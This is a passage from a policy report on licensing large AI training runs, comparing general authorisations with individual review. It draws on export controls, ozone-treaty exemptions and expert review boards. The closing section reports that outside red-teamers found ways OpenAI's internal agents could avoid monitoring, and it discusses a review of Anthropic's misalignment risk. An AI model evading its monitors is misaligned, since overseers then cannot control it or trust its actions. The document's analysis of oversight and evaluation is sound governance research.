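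Individual review can also be less thorough than it appears. GAO found that the departments advising BIS could not easily see all the relevant files. Some officials had recommended refusal just to trigger the dispute process, in which BIS shares more information. The Defense Department also identified seven licences from which it said BIS had removed conditions agreed by the Operating Committee. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, saying the conditions were redundant or did not apply.

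Licensing decisions can change with policy even when the procedure stays the same. Between 2018 and 2023, BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications (67%) involving Chinese companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16 new licences for Entity List companies from any country. An applicant for an AI licence would face the same uncertainty after a change of government.

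### The same choice for AI chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to almost the whole world but relaxed them for small orders and trusted recipients. Under its low-volume exception, a buyer in most countries could receive about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. For most countries outside a group of close allies, larger orders counted towards a national cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027.

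Trusted data-centre companies could go beyond the cap. Those based in the United States or eighteen allied countries could apply for universal validated end-user status, which let them build across most of the world as long as they kept no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside that group. Companies based elsewhere could apply for national status, one country at a time, with an allowance that rose to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

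The consortium's 4,000 chips would have exceeded the annual limit for the low-volume exception, but three affiliated hospitals buying 1,333 each would all have qualified if officials had not noticed the connection. Any general authorisation with a size limit has this problem. A developer could split one large training run into several smaller ones, each starting from the previous run's weights. The MIRI draft agreement partly addresses this by capping post-training at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model, but its definitions do not make clear whether successive post-training runs count together towards the cap. A general authorisation for AI should count all the compute used to train a model, whoever supplied it.

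The tiers were never tested in practice, because in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In its annual report, BIS calls the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have alienated American allies.

Older licence requirements for advanced chips were still in the regulations in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, permissions for Cerebras and Nvidia to ship chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia came with a demand for dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States, so officials had to negotiate each case. Even chip licences for allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported that BIS had signalled more regulatory activity for the second half of 2026.

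Besides delay, individual licensing carries a risk that officials will use their power to bargain, as the Gulf licences illustrate. An official who can refuse a project can also ask for something in return for approving it, whether or not that makes the project safer. A general authorisation with published terms gives officials much less opportunity to do this.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced by Senator Jim Banks on 30 April, would use both routes for the same chips. It would forbid BIS to issue a general licence for data-centre AI chips going to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to companies headquartered there. BIS would have to send each proposed licence to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. It would generally have to refuse licences outright for chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or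 more (an H100 scores 15,840).

For most other destinations, the bill would remove the licence requirement if a "trusted United States person" kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would need approved security measures and annual audits or attestations. It would also have to keep at least half of its chip capacity in the United States, and owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. The sponsors evidently think a general authorisation is safe as long as a vetted company stays in control and a rival state could not take over. The Senate referred the bill to its banking committee on the day Banks introduced it, and BillTrack50's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists no later action.

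### Carve-outs, presumptions and the whitelist

The MIRI draft agreement has three provisions that could spare some AI developers a full review. The carve-outs for activities such as medical technology could become general authorisations if the Coalition Technical Body wrote them for classes of runs and waived separate approval for each run, but the draft does not clearly allow that waiver. The technical body can pause a single run or a whole class of runs, which is a useful safeguard if the first model in a class proves more capable than expected.

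The draft allows a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A reviewer still decides on each run individually, but approves it unless the evidence against it is strong enough. The draft does not specify how strong that evidence must be. It would be sensible to add the American rule that a refusal must come with reasons and a legal basis.

Scher and colleagues also use presumptions for the chip trade. Sales between parties to the agreement have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders have a presumption of denial. Transfers of chipmaking equipment have no presumption of approval, even between parties, and need the consent of both the United States and China. They treat equipment more strictly because chips last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing them for many. By the same reasoning, the authority should be slow to presume approval for a model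 whose developer plans to publish the weights, because the weights will last indefinitely.

The third device, the AI Technique Whitelist, approves methods instead of projects. A run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the list, but using them does not by itself make the run lawful. The whitelist would make general authorisations safer, because a limit on FLOP alone becomes looser as training methods improve, and restricting the methods as well would slow this loosening. But a researcher who invented a safer way to train models could not use it at scale until the technical body changed the list.

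Developers often need to adjust a run after it has started, for instance when training becomes unstable. The draft therefore has the technical body approve a set of small changes in advance, which the developer can make and then report. This puts a limited general authorisation inside each individual approval. It could save a great deal of time, provided the listed changes really are small.

### What the choice does to the workload

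Suppose an AI authority receives 400 applications a year, each needs 120 hours of expert review, and a reviewer has 1,500 working hours a year. These figures are invented.

- Individual licences for everyone: 400 × 120 = 48,000 hours, and 48,000 ÷ 1,500 = 32 reviewers.
- A general authorisation that covers 70% of runs: 280 developers classify their own runs and go ahead, and 120 apply. The review takes 120 × 120 = 14,400 hours, or 9.6 reviewers, so the authority needs about 10.
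- Misfiled runs: if 1% of the 280 do not really qualify, 2.8 runs a year escape review.

An authority that requires individual licences for everyone but can hire only 10 reviewers can decide 125 cases a year. After one year it has a backlog of 275, and a new applicant will wait more than two years. In practice this bans most exempted runs, although nobody has decided to ban them. Given the staffing record at BIS, an AI authority should not count on getting the 32 reviewers it would need to keep up.

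Three escaped runs a year could easily include the most dangerous run of the year, because a developer who misfiles on purpose is likely to have a project that would fail review. Honest mistakes would mostly be tolerable. Penalties deter some deliberate misfiling. BIS imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, including $95 million on Cadence Design Systems for exporting chip-design products to Chinese parties on the Entity List. But a fine cannot recover a model that has already been copied.

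The authority could spend some of the hours it saves on a quick screening of every self-classified run before it starts. At 10 hours each, 280 screenings take 2,800 hours, or 1.9 reviewers. If the screening catches half of the misfiled runs, the results compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Runs that escape review each year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licences for all | 32 | 0 |
| General authorisation for 70% | 10 | 2.8 |
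| General authorisation for 70%, with screening | 12 | 1.4 |

The zero in the first row means only that somebody looked at every run. Reviewers make mistakes too, especially when they have a backlog. The screening has to come before training, whereas export agencies usually check after goods have shipped. Of the 1,840 checks BIS made on foreign buyers in fiscal 2025, only 54 took place before shipment.

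A simpler way to prevent honest mistakes is to answer questions in advance. An exporter who is unsure how to classify a product can ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is supposed to answer within 14 days. An AI authority could offer the same service, and developers would have good reason to use it if a written answer protected them from penalties.

### Which runs suit which route

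General authorisations work best for training runs where an outsider can check that the conditions are met without judging the developer's intentions. One example is a model that reads X-rays and is trained only on medical images with an established method. It has no general language ability, many hospitals want something similar, and an inspector can confirm the data and architecture in a few hours. Perception systems for self-driving cars are another example. The case for a general authorisation is stronger if the weights stay in a monitored data centre, because the authority can then stop the model's use if allowing it was a mistake.

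An individual licence is better where approval depends on the run's purpose or on a forecast of the finished model's capabilities. That includes general-purpose language models, runs that use new training techniques, and safety research that deliberately creates dangerous behaviour to study it. Developers should also need one if they plan to release the weights or if their run is far above the threshold. With few such applications, the authority can spend more than 120 hours on each and still have time to decide whether the applicant has met the required standard of proof.

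The medical consortium needs an individual licence, because the same chips and code could produce a general chatbot. If the first run goes well, the authority could offer a licence like Britain's open individual licence for later versions, limited to the same code, type of data and total compute. The consortium could then update its model every year without a full review, but it would have to apply again to make the model larger.

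## What an applicant must show

An authority that licenses training runs one at a time must tell applicants what evidence to file and decide whether to approve or refuse a run when that evidence is inconclusive. The MIRI draft agreement gives reviewers wide access to a project but few criteria for judging it. Article IV(2)(a) lets the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) demand any further documents beyond the training code, training data and FLOP estimate, and the CTB can refuse a run if it gets too little access to the data.

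Under the draft, reviewers work at the data centre or through secure channels that the CTB has approved. They work under supervision, with a log of what each person viewed and safeguards against copying. Scher and colleagues meant these rules to protect sensitive material such as health records, trade secrets and classified data. For the FLOP estimate, an applicant counts either the operations it actually performs or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that low-precision arithmetic does not make a run look smaller.

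Reviewers who have access to an applicant's data may still not understand what is in it. If the medical consortium's 10 trillion tokens were all English text, they would come to about 7.5 trillion words, and someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 57,000 years to finish. Reviewers will have to search and sample the data with software, and a developer who wanted to hide something could prepare for that.

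The required filing also omits most of what a reviewer would want to know: why anyone needs the model, why a smaller run would not do, who will hold the weights, and why the result should be safe. The CTB could request all of this, but applicants would not know in advance what answers would be good enough. Above the Strict Threshold, the applicant bears the burden of proof because the run stays illegal until the CTB authorises it. For smaller runs, a presumption of approval moves that burden to the reviewers.

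### Two tests from the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has used written tests of need for more than thirty years. Its parties adopted the essential-use test in 1992, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, for substances such as the CFCs in asthma inhalers and the halons in fire extinguishers. They added the critical-use test in 1997, in the Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests before planting. An exemption has to meet every condition in its column.

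| Condition | Essential use | Critical use (methyl bromide) |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life | Going without the gas for this use would significantly disrupt a market |
| Alternatives | No available substitute is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment | The same, but counting only substitutes that are available to this user and suit the crop and circumstances |
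| Minimisation | Users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and emissions | Users have taken all technically and economically feasible steps to do so |
| Stocks | Stored and recycled supplies are too small or too poor in quality, bearing in mind developing countries' needs | The same |
| Research | No condition | There is an appropriate effort to evaluate and commercialise substitutes and get them through national regulators. Developed countries must have research programmes in place. Developing countries must show that they will adopt substitutes once these prove suitable, or that they have applied for help in finding them, or both |
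| Production | Any production comes on top of what developing countries need for basic domestic purposes | No condition |

The critical-use test is less strict about need, because the government making the request decides for itself whether a market would suffer. The treaty's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), reviews the other conditions but has no mandate to judge that one, according to its *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The panel can recommend the full amount, recommend less, or say it cannot assess the request and ask for more information. The parties to the treaty then decide on the request.

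Growers apply to the treaty body through their national governments. In the United States, they sent technical and economic data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used the data to prepare a national request. EPA (2004) encouraged users in similar circumstances to apply together. An AI authority could also encourage joint applications. Ten hospitals that each want a diagnostic model might need only one training run between them, and a joint application would make that clear.

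### The record in tonnes

Developed countries had to stop producing and importing methyl bromide for non-exempt uses by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. These are the amounts that governments requested and the parties approved for critical uses, in tonnes:

| Year | Developed: requested | Developed: approved | Developing: requested | Developing: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | – | – |
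| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | – | – |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | – | – |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | – | – |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | – | – |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,867 | – | – |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | – | – |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | – | – |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | – | – |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | – | – |
| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 505 | 333 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 494 | 388 |
| 2017 | 38.3 | 35.1 | 303 | 255 |
| 2018 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 264 | 210 |
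| 2019 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 113 | 82.3 |
| 2020 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 77.2 | 54.9 |
| 2021 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 55.3 | 35.6 |
| 2022 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 2023 | 19.5 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| 2024 | 18.4 | 3.9 | – | – |
| 2025 | 2.9 | 2.9 | – | – |

The approval for 2023 exceeds the request because the parties gave Australia another 14.49 tonnes when registration of a substitute was delayed. The last exemption in the table went to Canada, which has undertaken not to request one for 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

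Refusals explain little of the decline. Over the whole period the parties approved about 86% of the tonnage that developed countries requested, and requests fell about as fast as approvals. Governments may have asked for less because they expected the experts to object. Each government also had to reapply for later years, with a plan for phasing out the gas and evidence of research into substitutes. These requirements probably contributed more to the decline than the occasional cuts to requested amounts.

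Exemptions lasted longest for strawberries. American tomato growers were approved for 2,476 tonnes in 2006, 54 in 2012 and none after that. Americans growing strawberries for fruit were approved for 1,731 tonnes in 2006 and still had 232 in 2016, which was 86% of all the tonnage approved for developed countries that year. Exemptions lasted even longer for the nurseries that raise strawberry runners, the young plants sold to fruit farms. Australia's runner nurseries received between 28.9 and 29.8 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2023.

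Yet Spain's strawberry growers went from 556 tonnes in 2005 to almost none in 2007. This suggests that "no feasible alternative" depends heavily on what a government is willing to make its farmers try. It does not prove that the Americans were bluffing, because soils, climates and pests differ.

### What counts as having no alternative

Canada's requests for its runners show how much the phrase leaves open to interpretation. Growers on Prince Edward Island wanted methyl bromide because the authorities could not confirm that a substitute, chloropicrin, would stay out of drinking water. But the mixture they already used was 40% chloropicrin, and it had not contaminated the water. According to Tateya's *Methyl Bromide Overseas Circumstances*, the experts therefore declined to recommend the request for 2017, also noting that Canada had not funded research into substitutes since 2014. Canada put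 its request on hold at the parties' 2015 meeting, so they did not approve it then, though TEAP's later figures list the full 5.261 tonnes as approved for 2017. For 2023, Canada asked to depart from the experts' advice, citing the economic impact on a single producer, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXIV/9* allowed 4.65 tonnes.

A government can create a lack of alternatives through its own rules. The province accepts only mixtures of methyl bromide and chloropicrin, so the island's growers cannot use products that work elsewhere. A state that wanted its own frontier model could likewise forbid its hospitals to use foreign ones, then apply for an exemption on the ground that the hospitals had no alternative. The test for an AI exemption should disregard obstacles that the applicant's own government could remove.

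The condition on existing stocks may be the most useful one for AI, where the equivalent of a stored chemical is an already trained model. The ozone treaty's experts have applied it with very different results. In 1993 and 1994 they found that no halon request could meet it because enough halon was already in storage, and the current experts think this still holds in the near term, according to Ozone Secretariat (2026). American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the country's whole exemption for 2005, but the United States still acquired 7,613 tonnes of new gas for exempted uses in 2005. TEAP points out that private firms own the stocks and might not release them to the users in question. The parties later tightened the rule, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9* made countries use stocks to cover any gap between exempted use and permitted new supply.

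CFC exemptions under the essential-use test took about as long to end. The American allowance was 4,263 tonnes in 1996, 3,735 in 2000, 1,902 in 2005 and 92 in 2010, its last year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties*. For 2005 the parties approved almost everything governments requested for inhalers. The one exception in the Ozone Secretariat's *Essential use nominations* was Hungary's nomination for 1.75 tonnes, which looked to the experts like a company's request with incomplete information.

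Methyl bromide use has lasted much longer where nobody has to prove a lack of alternatives. Fumigating traded goods against pests, for quarantine and before shipment, has a standing exemption. Countries used about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), or closer to 10,000 according to TEAP (2025). Either figure is thousands of times Canada's last exemption. TEAP says substitutes exist for these uses too, including most treatment before shipment. The comparison is loose because quarantine serves a different purpose from growing strawberries, but it counts against any general authorisation that never requires users to look for alternatives.

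A test of alternatives can end exemptions if users have to pass it repeatedly, but the methyl bromide parties took nine years to cut the annual total by 97%. Of all the methyl bromide they approved for developed countries up to 2025, 64% was for the first three years. That pace would be a serious problem for AI because models trained during three lenient years would still exist after the authority became stricter, whereas a fumigant is used up. An AI authority would therefore have to be strict from the first application.

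### Proving that a project is research

An applicant who wants to do safety research will find it hard to show that society needs one particular experiment. The parties to the London Convention and London Protocol, two treaties against dumping at sea, instead judge whether a project really is research. They apply this test to ocean fertilisation, which means adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton will grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2008 the parties agreed that only legitimate scientific research should go ahead, and in 2010 they adopted a framework for assessing which projects qualify.

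Under the framework, the authority first reviews the science. The proposal must address a question whose answer would add to scientific knowledge, and must justify its methods, scale, timing and location. Money must not influence the design, and nobody may profit directly from the experiment. The researchers must accept peer review and commit to publishing the results. The authority assesses environmental risk only after this scientific review. It considers the site, the likely exposure and effects, how uncertain the estimates are, and how the team would monitor the experiment and respond if something went wrong. Experiments of any size must be assessed.

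In 2012 a company put roughly 100 tonnes of iron compound into the Pacific off western Canada, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. The expected financial gain alone would have disqualified the project under the international framework for assessing ocean fertilization research. But the framework was not binding, and the 2013 amendment that would make it binding had still not entered into force in 2025.

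Most of these criteria would also apply to AI safety experiments. A laboratory that wants to train a deceptive model should name the hypothesis, explain why 10^23 FLOP would not be enough to test it, and say which result would prove it wrong. The ban on profit is harder to apply, because the laboratories with the most relevant expertise also sell AI, and a safety method may well improve their products. A reasonable version would stop the applicant from deploying the model or using it to train commercial ones. The applicant should have to publish its findings but not the model's weights.

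### What a safety argument can establish before training

Reviewers can check that the training data leave out, say, laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, that the code uses only whitelisted techniques, and that the data centre is hard to steal from. They can also compare the planned model with existing ones. If a similar model of the same size, trained with the same methods, has shown no catastrophic abilities in years of use, the new one will probably not have them either.

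That comparison weakens whenever methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. An applicant whose safety argument is based on old models must therefore also make a promise about the methods it will use, and inspectors must be able to check that promise.

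Smaller trial runs also help, because developers can often use them to predict how a larger model's average error will fall. Particular abilities are much harder to predict. A model's skill at finding software flaws can jump while its ability to guess the next word improves steadily. Nobody can show in advance that a model will behave well in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be certain why an existing model made a particular choice, let alone why a model that does not exist yet would make one.

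The authority should require applicants to prove what can be checked before training, and cover the rest with conditions such as a maximum size, tests on partly trained versions, results that would stop the run, and no release of weights without a new decision. It should not require proof that the finished model will be safe, because no honest applicant could supply it, and applications that claimed to would deserve distrust. A project whose safety depends on an ability that no available test can detect should not get an exemption.

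If no agreed way exists to measure a danger, an exemption test for it that regulators develop with applicants would let those applicants help define what counts as dangerous. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a US federal framework with evaluations for loss of control and for AI that speeds up its own development. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, objected that there is no agreed way to measure either, and that the government would develop the methods with the companies it evaluates.

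### When the deadline passes

Under the same OpenAI proposal, the most capable models would have to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, before public release. The centre could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed a statutory deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

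Khan calls this the crux of the document, because the requirement would have the least force when the evaluators are busiest. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies funding of about $100 million a year for the centre, but Khan expects it to be short of experts, because industry pays them more. OpenAI's clause keeps an agency from stopping a product indefinitely by doing nothing. This evaluator has no veto, so when it misses a deadline the public loses information but not a chance to block the product. A moratorium authority does have a veto, and automatic approval would take it away whenever the authority missed a deadline.

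Reviewers would also be more likely to miss the deadline on dangerous projects, because these tend to be more complicated. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of an authority's 400 applications a year are dangerous, and that reviewers miss the deadline on half of the dangerous applications but only 10% of the harmless ones.

- Late decisions: 10% of 380 is 38 harmless runs, and 50% of 20 is 10 dangerous ones.
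- If silence means approval, 10 dangerous runs go ahead without a completed review.
- If silence means refusal, 38 harmless projects have to wait or give up.

An applicant could raise its own chances under the first rule by filing a mountain of documents just before a holiday.

The MIRI draft agreement requires written approval for training above the Monitored Threshold, so an applicant who gets no reply may not proceed. The ozone treaty also grants no exemption without a decision, but its applicants know the schedule. Governments file essential-use requests nine months before the annual meeting, or six months for halons, and the experts report three months before it. Nine months is a long wait for a 22-day training run, but not for a hospital project that takes years to plan.

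Khan suggests an extension in place of automatic release. For runs above the ban's threshold, the authority could have one fixed-length extension, after which the application fails unless a named official signs an approval. A refusal by default should not count against the applicant next time, and the authority should have to explain the delay.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency by notifying the secretariat, and experts judge afterwards whether the use qualified. That is a poor model for large training runs, because the weights would still exist even if reviewers later found that the run should not have happened. In a pandemic, a faster review before the run would be safer than no prior review.

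### The consortium's case

The consortium would meet the need requirement of the essential-use test, because diagnosis matters for health. It would struggle to show that 10^24 FLOP is not enough, but it can gather the evidence lawfully. Training on the first 3.3 trillion of its 10 trillion tokens would use 10^24 FLOP and take about a week. The consortium could do that much under ordinary approval, test the model, and apply for the remaining two-thirds only if the results fell short.

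Suppose it also trains two smaller models and measures how often each misses a disease (again, the figures are invented):

- At 10^22 FLOP the model misses 10% of cases, at 10^23 it misses 8%, and at 10^24 it misses 6.4%. Each tenfold increase multiplies the error by 0.8.
- Tripling the compute is about 0.48 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and 0.8^0.48 ≈ 0.90.
- Forecast at 3×10^24 FLOP: 6.4% × 0.90 ≈ 5.8%.

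The exemption would then prevent about six missed diagnoses for every 1,000 patients with the disease. That is a real benefit, but cleaner data or a second reading by a doctor might achieve as much, so the consortium should have to try such measures first. Reviewers should also take into account that developers usually tune a run to its planned length, so a model stopped a third of the way through may do worse than one designed for 10^24 FLOP from the start.

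An even stronger objection is that the consortium could post-train an existing model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train by the figures Scher and colleagues use, which is more than the consortium is requesting. If only 300 billion of the consortium's 10 trillion tokens are medical, most of its run would repeat the training on general text that existing models have already had. Training a model of the consortium's proposed size on the medical tokens alone would fit within the draft's limit on post-training.

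The consortium could answer that nobody outside the original developer knows exactly what went into an existing model, so its test scores might be inflated by questions it saw in training. It could add that a model trained only on medical material would have fewer dangerous general abilities. Both are fair points, but the second holds only if the consortium drops the general text from its training data, and then it may no longer need 3×10^24 FLOP. On this evidence, the authority should refuse the exemption, approve the smaller run, and invite the consortium to reapply with a direct comparison between its model and an adapted open one.

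## Technical review boards

Before refusing the medical consortium's exemption, someone has to judge whether its error forecast is believable and whether an adapted open model would work as well. Few officials have the expertise to do this. Treaties that allow technical exceptions usually refer such questions to a technical review board, a panel of experts that examines an application and advises or decides on it. Good members know the industry from the inside, but most people with that knowledge work for the industry, used to, or might want to, so they may have conflicts of interest.

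### How existing panels choose their members

TEAP, the ozone treaty's expert panel, works largely through specialist committees, and its methyl bromide committee examined the strawberry growers' requests. The Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lived toxic chemicals such as DDT, has a review committee that recommends which chemicals to add to the treaty. The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tells the organisation's head how new science affects the chemical weapons ban.

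| Panel | Members | Who appoints them | Term | Who gets the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAP | About 18 to 22 | The parties to the treaty | Up to four years, renewable | The parties |
| Methyl bromide committee | About 20 | Its co-chairs, in consultation with TEAP | Up to four years, renewable | TEAP, then the parties |
| Stockholm review committee | 31 | The parties, from government nominations | Four years, at most two terms in a row | The parties |
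| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | 25 | The Director-General, from government nominations | Three years, at most two terms in a row | The Director-General |

The Stockholm committee has a fixed number of seats for each region: eight each for Africa and for Asia and the Pacific, seven for Western countries, five for Latin America and the Caribbean, and three for Central and Eastern Europe. TEAP aims for about half its members to come from developing countries. Its members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments. Regional balance makes a panel's findings easier to accept, but with fixed regional seats, an AI board could easily end up with several members who have never trained a large model. A cap on the number of seats per country would be less likely to cause this problem. On a board of fifteen, for example, a limit of three seats per country would prevent the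 United States and China together from outvoting the other members.

The OPCW's appointment method is the simplest, but it would work badly under the MIRI draft agreement, where a Director-General hoping for a second term might choose experts who suit the United States and China. Scientific academies could nominate candidates instead, and the parties could appoint them for a single three-year term, since members who cannot be reappointed have less reason to please whoever appoints them. If a third of the board left each year, the authority would need five new experts annually. To prevent governments from getting rid of members whose opinions they dislike, removal should require a stated cause, such as an undeclared conflict of interest, and a two-thirds vote of the other members.

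Members of these treaty panels are volunteers. The ozone treaty's trust fund pays travel costs for experts from developing countries, but other experts depend on their governments or employers. That would be a bad arrangement for AI, because the employers best able to lend out an expert for months are the companies that want licences. An AI board should pay its members properly, though it is unlikely to match industry pay.

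### Disputes over conflicts of interest

A few members with conflicts of interest can change the result of a vote. In February 2005, an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted on whether Bextra and Vioxx, two painkillers that raise the risk of heart attacks, should be on sale. Ten of the 32 members had ties to the manufacturers.

| Drug | Full committee | The ten members with ties | Everyone else |
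|---|---|---|---|
| Bextra | 17 for, 13 against | 9 for, 1 against | 8 for, 12 against |
| Vioxx | 17 for, 15 against | 9 for, 1 against | 8 for, 14 against |

The drugs would have lost both votes if those ten members had stood aside. Doctors who already believe in a drug are more likely to agree to work with its maker, so this doesn't prove that the companies bought anyone's opinion. But recusal would have been right in either case, because the public could not tell the two explanations apart.

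In 2007, Congress limited how often the FDA could waive its conflict-of-interest rules for members of its advisory committees. It dropped the limit in 2012, after complaints that the rules were keeping qualified experts off the committees. An AI authority should expect the same pressure, probably sooner, because it would recruit from a much smaller field.

The ozone treaty's parties had a similar argument in 2004, when the first large requests for methyl bromide exemptions arrived. They ordered a review of the methyl bromide committee's member rotation, required expertise and conflict-of-interest forms, and adopted new working procedures later that year. In 2012 they gave TEAP and its committees new terms of reference, with a code of conduct and guidelines on disclosure and recusal.

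Disclosure does little to address a conflict of interest that lies with a member's government. The Indian member of the Stockholm committee opposed restrictions on endosulfan, a pesticide whose makers included a company owned by the Indian government. The committee normally works by consensus, but its rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort. It used such a vote to move endosulfan forward, and the parties added the chemical to the treaty in 2011, with exemptions for some uses. An American or Chinese expert on an AI board could be in the same position whenever a national champion applied for a licence. The board could not sensibly exclude either country's experts from every such case, but it could prevent any one country's experts from blocking a decision.

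### The shortage of independent AI experts

Most of the people who know how to train the largest AI models work for a few companies, which keep many of their methods secret. A professor who has read all the published research may still not know what a leading laboratory tried last month. Retired engineers are not much help either, because the field is so young.

Suppose that 5,000 people in the world have recent first-hand experience of training frontier models. This figure and the shares below are only illustrative.

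- If 80% work for AI companies, 1,000 remain.
- If 60% of those left a company within the past two years or still own shares in one, 400 remain.
- If one in ten of the rest would accept a public post, the authority has 40 candidates.

A board of fifteen and a staff of ten reviewers would need 25 of those 40 people. A second regulator of the same size, perhaps a national one, could not fill its 25 posts from the remaining 15. Stricter rules on independence make the shortage worse, so the benefit of each rule has to outweigh the loss of the experts it excludes.

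Members of a technical review board should probably be barred from owning shares in the companies they review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company looks for, among other things, outside evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Under a moratorium, the ban would have to cover shares in every AI company, because refusing one company an exemption may help its rivals.

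Waiting periods before joining the board are harder to justify. Someone who left a laboratory two years ago has few current secrets and fewer obligations, but their technical knowledge is also two years old. A shorter wait of six months or a year, with recusal from the former employer's cases for several years, would preserve more of the expertise. A waiting period after serving on the board may do more good, because members' decisions may affect their chances of a future job at a laboratory but not the salary they have already earned.

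Existing standards are weak on evaluator independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also cannot address an evaluator's fear of losing access next time. Bak-Coleman is a severe critic of the forum, but these gaps are specific, and a licensing authority could close them in its own rules.

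Friendships between reviewers and AI company staff are harder to regulate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and one of the best-known outside evaluators of frontier AI, has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. By that standard, METR would probably have to recuse itself from reviewing Anthropic.

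The accountant's rule, applied strictly, might leave no one who could do the work, because the field is small and its members share offices, houses and friends. A board could require members to declare close relationships and exclude them from cases involving a partner, relative or housemate, while accepting that most will have acquaintances at the applicant. It should also recruit some people from neighbouring fields, since experts in statistics, computer security and biosecurity can check large parts of an application without having worked at an AI company. On a board of fifteen, perhaps five members would need direct experience of frontier training.

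### What outside reviewers have managed

METR's work in 2026 is the best available evidence of how much outsiders can learn about a frontier developer. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it free access to models and tokens. From 21 July to 11 August, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their access to the company's code, internal documents and monitor configurations, and their interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers.

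In three weeks, or about 240 hours of work if each worked 40 hours a week, the two reviewers found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about, including ways in which agents could have avoided monitoring. So a very small team with the right access can find problems that a large company has missed. OpenAI received the full findings in a 61-page report, and the public got a shorter account. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR had not evaluated that claim. A licensing board would need time for a second visit, since its approval might depend on whether the repairs worked.

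Reviewers learn less when they only read what a company has written. In October, METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal risk report, and call the review "relatively lightweight". They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After reading material that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

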